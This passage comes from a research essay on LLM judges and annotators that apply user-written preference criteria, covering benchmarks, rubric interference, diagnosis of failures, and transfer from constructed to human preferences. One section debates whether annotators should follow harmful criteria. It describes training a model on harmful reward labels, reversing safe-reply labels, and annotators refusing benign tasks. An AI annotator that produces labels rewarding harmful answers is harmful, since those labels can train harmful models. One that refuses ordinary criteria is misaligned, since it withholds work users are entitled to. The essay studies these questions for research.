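| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4% | 0.0% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results show that models with similar general abilities can differ greatly in whether they will give a wrong answer on request. Reasoning helped Qwen3-235B overall, as it helped the judges on TradeoffBench, but in the question correction category the model scored 5.9% with reasoning and 34.8% without.

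Writing a false answer isn't the same as choosing one, but the benchmark's grading also provides evidence about choosing, because an LLM judge has to mark a wrong answer as a success in this category. The first judge's scores were 88% accurate when compared with those of human experts. The researchers then picked the best judge for each category, explained the scoring in more detail and added examples, which raised accuracy to 98%. They don't report separate figures for incorrect answers, but with so little error left overall, the judges must have accepted many responses that they would normally reject. Detailed instructions may therefore do a lot to help judges follow criteria that oppose their defaults, at least when it's clear to the judge why a wrong answer should pass.

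*Inverse IFEval* assumes that all models share the same habits. *ReFormBench* (2026) instead asks each model a question without formatting rules, then uses the answer to decide which formatting the model must change. It also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 test for coding agents that observes their behaviour without the rules before testing rules that oppose it. The same approach would work for annotators. The tester would record the annotator's default choice on every pair, then report accuracy separately for the pairs where the criterion requires a different choice.

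### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

A constitution usually contains several rules, and an annotator that can apply each one alone may not apply them reliably together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this problem rubric interference. The researchers had models judge a response against one criterion at a time, then against the whole list in a single prompt. They also compared shorter lists with longer ones, shuffled the order of the criteria, and added criteria from unrelated conversations. None of these changes should have affected the verdict on a given criterion.

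On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations. When the researchers repeated an evaluation, every model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so randomness wasn't the cause. The 36% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a conversation counts as a mismatch if even one verdict changes. On individual criteria, the model's verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time. If a conversation had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, that rate would produce a complete match for about 30% of conversations.

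The researchers then trained models to make their joint verdicts match the ones they gave for each criterion alone. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, Qwen3-8B's complete matches rose from 22% to 59%, but Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench. Matching doesn't show that either verdict is correct, and the criteria weren't chosen to oppose the models' defaults. Interference might be worse for a criterion that does oppose them, because a model could use the accompanying criteria that fit its defaults as a reason to ignore it.

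### Working out why an annotator failed

Suppose an annotator has to prefer the ruder of two replies and keeps choosing the polite one. It might have misunderstood "rude", fallen back on its preference for politeness, or let other criteria affect its choice. It might also refuse to choose at all. Three questions about the same pair can distinguish these causes:

| Cause | "Which reply is ruder?" | "Prefer the ruder reply" | The same rule in a list of five |
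|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the criterion | often wrong | often wrong | often wrong |
| Falls back on its defaults | right | chooses the polite reply | chooses the polite reply |
| Refuses | right, or no answer | no usable answer | no usable answer |
| Criteria affect one another | right | right | depends on the other rules |

AI annotators often misread even ordinary criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. An annotator could similarly treat "rude" as "unhelpful". GPT-3.5-Turbo's defaults seem to explain why it failed to follow rules that GPT-4o could follow, but nobody asked it the factual questions that would rule out misreading.

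*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps on a large scale by asking 21 judges to choose between responses in 50,013 pairs and to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Excluding two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weigh the attributes, but they also perceive some attributes differently. In these cases, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

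**Defaults** leave a pattern that the tester can measure by also running the opposite instruction. Suppose the annotator always prefers politeness by default, ignores the instruction on a share $f$ of pairs, and applies it with accuracy $a$ on the rest. Its accuracy would be

$$\text{prefer the politer reply: } f + (1-f)a \qquad \text{prefer the ruder reply: } (1-f)a$$

The difference between the two scores is $f$, the share of pairs on which the annotator followed its defaults. If it scores 96% on the polite version and 66% on the rude one, $f$ is about 30%, and it applied the rule with about 94% accuracy on the other pairs. An annotator whose only problem was judging politeness would score equally badly on both versions.

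A tester who counts every missing answer as wrong will mistake refusals for errors. But an answer can also be missing because of a formatting mistake, so someone has to read the unusable answers to find the refusals. In Pan and colleagues' test on the 23 harder pairs, Qwen3.5-9B gave only 29 usable answers out of 46, although nothing about the task was objectionable.

If the cause is interference, the tester can apply each rule in a separate prompt and combine the verdicts with a formula. This also gets around defaults, as long as the annotator answers the factual question correctly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from labelled examples, which raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A weight can be negative, so the same attribute can count for or against a response. For example, longer responses tended to win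 in one of their datasets and lose in another. To favour rudeness, a developer could ask the model which reply is more polite and give politeness a negative weight, without asking it to prefer a rude reply.

Adding annotators won't necessarily help if they share a fault. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) report in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that the majority vote of five judges was wrong on 37% of the pairs in LLMBar, a dataset by Zeng and colleagues which includes polished answers that don't follow the instruction.

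### Should an annotator comply?

The case for following a user's criteria over an annotator's defaults is strongest when neither response is bad. In Jia and colleagues' data, the criteria that could explain a winning response were no different overall from those that could explain a losing one, because some people want detail and others want a short answer. When the team ranked models by one length preference and then by its opposite, the two rankings correlated at −0.83. An annotator that falls back on its defaults would produce nearly the same ranking for both groups of users, and that ranking would be badly wrong for one group.

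Auditing preference data requires annotators that can follow preferences nobody should hold. Suppose a company wants to know whether its data rewards false answers. The annotator has to apply the rule "prefer the false answer" so that the auditor can compare its choices with the labels. If it keeps choosing true answers, the rule will appear not to fit the labels even if the data does reward false answers, and the auditor will have no obvious sign of the error.

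The safety argument against compliance is that an annotator's labels can be used to train other models. Yu and colleagues trained a language model using 2,000 prompts and one written principle, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward and no new preference data. The principle asked for gentle refusals of harmful requests and fewer refusals of safe ones, and the training improved the model. But if the annotator would follow a harmful principle just as readily, someone could use the same procedure to train a harmful model with equally little data. The damage could also spread beyond the stated criterion. Puri and Prakash's reward models, trained on harmful medical answers, went on to favour harmful answers in other fields.

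Compliance also makes developers' mistakes more dangerous. If a developer accidentally reverses a column of labels or writes a rule backwards, a fully compliant annotator will reproduce the mistake across the whole dataset. An annotator that resists rewarding false or harmful answers would at least produce some odd results for the developer to investigate.

Some designers fix certain values in advance. *RightDiff* (2026), a reward model that writes its own rules for each comparison, is prompted not to count a refusal as a failure when the request warranted one. The model can still use different criteria elsewhere.

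Supporters of compliance can reply that predicting a preference isn't the same as endorsing it. An annotator that answers "this rater would choose the rude reply" is making a claim about the rater, which can be true even if rudeness is bad. This seems a sufficient answer for auditing, where the labels only describe the data. It is much weaker when the labels are used for training, because they record only which reply won, so a reward model learns the same thing whether the annotator was predicting or recommending. Anyone seeking harmful labels could also phrase the request as a prediction.

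Refusing doesn't protect much against simple reversals either. A person who wants labels favouring harmful answers can ask for the safer reply in each pair and swap the results, just as the reversed default annotator did. Refusal matters more when the criterion takes harmful expertise to apply. For example, reversing an ordinary judgement of quality wouldn't show which of two messages would put more pressure on an elderly person to hand over money.

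It therefore seems reasonable for annotators to follow unfamiliar criteria by default, with restrictions on criteria that would provide harmful expertise and on training with labels that favour false or harmful answers. Developers could enforce the second restriction more easily if they stored the criterion with every label, so that nobody later mistook predicted bad preferences for good ones.

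## Do results on constructed preferences carry over to human ones?

Results on constructed preferences carry over to human ones to some extent. Language models trained on the preferences of invented users have also done well with real people, though by smaller margins. But apparently nobody has scored many annotation methods on both constructed and human labels, so we don't know how well one score predicts the other. Scores on constructed labels are also likely to be too high, because designers leave out much of what makes human preferences hard to reproduce.

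### What constructed sets leave out

The constructed sets of Findeis and colleagues test one rule at a time, so the annotator never has to choose between a rude truth and a polite falsehood. People often have to make such trade-offs. A constitution that lists both honesty and kindness leaves that choice to the annotator. An annotator that resolves such conflicts badly can still score 100% on test pairs that contain none.

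A constructed rule also applies in every context, whereas human raters may want neutrality in a discussion of abortion but a straight answer about which laptop to buy. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule favouring responses that put neutrality ahead of information. It matched 58% of the labels it applied to in PRISM, where many conversations concern values or controversies, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A method that could learn only fixed rules would look perfect on a constructed set but get many of these human choices wrong.

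Most constructed pairs have an obvious winner. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks the higher-scoring response 98% of the time when the scores differ by 4, but only 60% of the time when they differ by 0.4. An annotator with a rough idea of the rule will do well on pairs with a large score difference and badly on pairs with a small one.

Constructed labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. Their highest-rated model was also their highest-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm proposes rules to explain every label, so it can be misled by labels that a rater chose by accident, which a constructed set doesn't contain.

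Finally, the designer wrote the rule down before generating any pairs, so a short sentence can always explain the labels. People may have reasons that they can't put into words. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this among 530 people who had rated responses for PRISM two years earlier. One model had learned a numerical representation of each person from those ratings, and another received a written description of them in its prompt. Participants liked the first model more than an unpersonalised one, and the second less. The second model's poor result mostly reflects its shorter responses, and the team used small models with prompts it hadn't optimised. But the first model kept some of its advantage after the team adjusted for length, and they suggest that it had learned preferences people can't articulate. An algorithm that writes rules of ten words or fewer would miss those preferences,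 and testing it on a constructed set would never reveal that.

### Two users and two groups

Findeis and colleagues also ran their algorithm on labels from real people. They chose two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences and derived three rules for each. From PRISM, they chose two groups of raters born in two different regions. Group A had ranked Mistral-7B unusually high, and Group B had ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. GPT-4o applied the constitutions, and they averaged the scores over six runs.

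| Labels from | Pairs | Default annotator | Own constitution | The other's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

The gains for the two users are tiny in absolute terms. The default annotator matched 10 of User A's 12 labels, and the constitution raised this to 11 in five runs and 12 in the sixth. For User B, the default annotator matched 8 of 9 labels, and the constitution raised this to 9 in half the runs.

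The researchers derived and tested each constitution on the same labels, and they prompted for rules specific to the samples shown, such as a rule about translation for a pair about translation. A rule like that can easily correct the pair it came from without helping to predict the user's next choice. The researchers accepted the lack of separate test data because they wanted to explain these labels rather than predict new ones.

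The gains amount to about six of 30 pairs for Group A and three or four of 80 for Group B. They are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the pairs. For Group A, they used only pairs in which Mistral-7B had won, so the rule "choose the response that sounds like Mistral-7B" would match all 30 labels. For Group B, they used only pairs in which Llama-2-7B had lost.

Group A's constitutions mostly favour concise responses, which might reflect what the group likes or just how Mistral-7B writes. Running the algorithm on Mistral-7B's wins among everyone outside Group A would help to distinguish the two. If it produced the same rule, that rule wouldn't explain why Group A ranked the model higher than others did.

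The results show that constitutions can steer GPT-4o in different directions on human data. With Group A's constitutions, GPT-4o matched only 38% of Group B's labels, well below chance, probably because Group B's constitutions often ask for more detail.

### Why these scores don't compare with the synthetic ones

Constitutions achieved 93.1% for User A, ten points above the default annotator, and 92.2% on the constructed aligned set, eight points below the default. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the constructed sets and GPT-4o for the real people. They also changed both the prompt that proposes rules and the one that applies them. Any of these changes could explain a difference in scores between the two experiments.

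Results on unseen pairs are more informative. In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 100 of Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and another 100 for harmlessness, then tested each on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. GPT-4o-mini did better with the matching constitution than without one on both datasets. The constitutions did transfer to new human labels, but Anthropic's raters chose the more helpful or less harmful response, so a designer could have written the main rule in advance.

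The benefit of a constitution is harder to find when human preferences are less specific. On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a constitution than without one. Constitutional annotators averaged under 70% on unseen human labels, both there and in the newer experiments by Clifford and colleagues. That is well below their scores on the constructed sets, partly because human labels are inconsistent.

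### Do simulated people choose as real people do?

Researchers often replace human raters with a language model playing a person. The model bases its labels on a written persona, so they are a more elaborate kind of constructed label. Several studies have compared these labels with real people's choices.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. The model received the person's demographics, a description of their values and a statement of what they wanted from AI, and then ranked the same four models. In one version it read the person's actual conversations, and in the other it held its own. The last column below, calculated from the published rank correlations, shows how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order.

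| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite out of four | Same order for a pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated person, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulated person, real conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The simulations were therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting individuals' preferences. Yet the four models' overall popularity among simulated people correlated at 0.98–0.99 with their popularity among real people. Both findings can be true because individual errors cancel out in an average. If 60% of people prefer model X to model Y, a simulator that always chose X would rank the two correctly without any information about individuals.

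Some errors in simulated preferences don't cancel out. Simulated people who held their own conversations ranked the first model in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. For real participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but the bias still distorts individual predictions. Simulated users also raised different subjects, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised abortion or Israel and Palestine. A constructed set may have similar gaps if a language model writes its prompts.

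In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) found that simulations can misidentify even a group's favourite option. They collected 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs, such as app screens and illustrations, and had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants. The distribution of simulated choices differed significantly from that of the human choices in 44% of the 78 tasks, and the most popular design was the same in 53%. With GPT-5.2, the figures were 38% and 65%. The difference between the two models was not significant, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement.

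The 44% probably understates how often the distributions differed. The studies averaged about 71 people each, so in a study of that size with two designs, a test would miss a 15-point difference more than half the time. Judging visual designs is also different from choosing between texts. The authors work for UXtweak Research, whose platform runs such studies with real people.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict a person's rating when given a description of their age, race, education and so on. The table compares the average error of the best overall model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, with that of always guessing the dataset's average rating.

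| What people rated | Scale | LLaMA-3.3-70B | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in conversations | 1–3 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity of comments | 1–5 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Offensiveness of comments | 1–5 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness of emails | 1–5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| How doctors talk to patients | 1–5 | 1.02 | 0.87 |

The politeness result is striking because politeness is one of the rules in the constructed sets, where GPT-3.5-Turbo matched all ten labels by default. Predicting how a particular person will score an ordinary email is much harder than recognizing that a deliberately rude reply is rude. The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage because they weren't given the average rating. A model could rank the emails correctly and still do worse in the comparison because it uses the scale differently from people.

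Real examples from a person seem to help more than a demographic sketch. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of judges that imitate individual evaluators, found that showing a judge a few of an evaluator's past judgements usually helped more than showing it someone else's, with the largest advantage at four to eight examples. Comparing an evaluator's own examples with someone else's is a useful control because it separates what a method learned about the person from what it would have learned from any labelled examples.

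### Training on invented users

The best evidence of transfer comes from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to read a few of a user's labelled pairs and write responses that suit that user. The training data contained over a million synthetic preferences. Language models wrote the personas and made the choices on their behalf.

On general questions, a simulated judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 82.6% of the time for new synthetic users. Fifty real people then labelled some pairs and compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred the trained model's responses 68.2% of the time. With real people, the trained model kept a little over half of its lead above 50%, even though all its training preferences were synthetic.

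The smaller lead partly results from how the team built the synthetic users. Many personas were too vague to determine a choice. One might favour a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, GPT-4o chose at random and added a detail to the persona that would produce the same choice next time. This reduced the labels' average entropy from 0.64 nats (a coin toss has 0.69) to 0.13. For a single pair, this is like choosing the same response 97% of the time instead of 66%. In both training and evaluation, the team also discarded comparisons in which the judge's answer changed with the order of the responses. This is most likely to happen in close comparisons, so discarding them probably raised the synthetic score.

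Singh and colleagues argue that consistent labels were crucial for transfer to real people. If so, simplifying synthetic labels to make them consistent can make the data better for training but worse for estimating how well a method will work with people.

The human result also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. Among synthetic users, a model trained with a standard preference method called IPO, apparently without personal examples, beat the original model 72.4% of the time, but the human study didn't include that model. It also didn't test the FSPO model with another user's labels, which would have measured the effect of personalisation directly. In *PRISM-X*, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences got most of the benefit of the personalised one.

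A second study, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), also reports that the improvements from a method developed on simulated users carried over in a test with 960 human participants. Both studies tested models that produce content for a user. An annotator instead has to reproduce a person's choices, so its results may carry over better or worse.

### A check to pass, or a forecast?

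A constructed test can serve as a minimum requirement. If a method can't find "prefer cats to dogs" in thirty clean labels, it probably won't find a subtler preference in noisy ones. Such a test takes little effort to run, and failures are easier to diagnose because the tester knows the right answer.

An annotator that fails an unaligned test may still do well with people who mostly share its defaults, because the failure is evidence only that it can't follow labels that oppose those defaults. On AlpacaEval, a tester who rejected every annotator that failed on reversed labels would have discarded the default GPT-4o annotator, even though it was the better one for ordinary human preferences.

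*TextBO* (2025), which uses simulated personas to compare optimisation methods, cites a proof that replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the population, like moving a test from New York to Jakarta. The proof assumes that methods receive only the overall result and that the evaluation doesn't depend on which method produced an output. This is a good defence of personas as a fair benchmark, but it doesn't show that persona scores predict results with people, because the best method in New York might not be the best in Jakarta.

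The published results of Findeis and colleagues allow a very small test of prediction. They scored five versions of their algorithm on the constructed sets and on reversed AlpacaEval labels, which come from people even though the direction is artificial. Here are the versions in order of their scores, with 1 as the best:

| Version | Aligned | Unaligned | Orthogonal | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
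| Five pairs in each prompt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No removal of duplicates | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Full algorithm | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral prompt only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| No testing or filtering | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with AlpacaEval | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – |

All three constructed sets identify the worst version. When that version is excluded, the correlations for the unaligned and orthogonal sets fall to 0.2 and 0, so these sets were almost no use for choosing among the other four. The aligned set predicts the order of those four perfectly, which is surprising because it leaves the least room for improvement. With three sets and four versions, chance alone would produce at least one perfect match about 12% of the time. Many of the differences between versions are also smaller than the variation between runs, and the constructed and human tests used different models. The results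 support using constructed sets to catch a broken method, but not to choose among working ones.

A proper study would need many more methods. *PRISM-X* reports a correlation of 0.99 across four models, which has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.0 by the usual approximation. With twenty methods and a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. The methods should also differ in kind, including default annotators, written constitutions, labelled examples and trained reward models, because results from twenty variants of one algorithm would be weak evidence about other kinds of method.

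Noisy scores would make the relationship look weaker than it is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{constructed}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}$$

If the two reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.67. The researchers would therefore need enough pairs and repeated judgements from the same people to estimate both reliabilities. They should also check whether constructed scores predict human results any better than a general measure of model ability. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce a high correlation even if the constructed preferences were irrelevant.

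The human study should include people whose preferences differ from the models' defaults, since otherwise the default annotators may score best. *PRISM-X* is a good starting point because the same 530 people gave preferences in 2023 and 2025. Each method could learn from a person's earlier choices and predict the later ones, then do the same for a simulated person whose choices follow a known rule. The models changed between the two years, which would make prediction harder, but 92% of the participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still applied.
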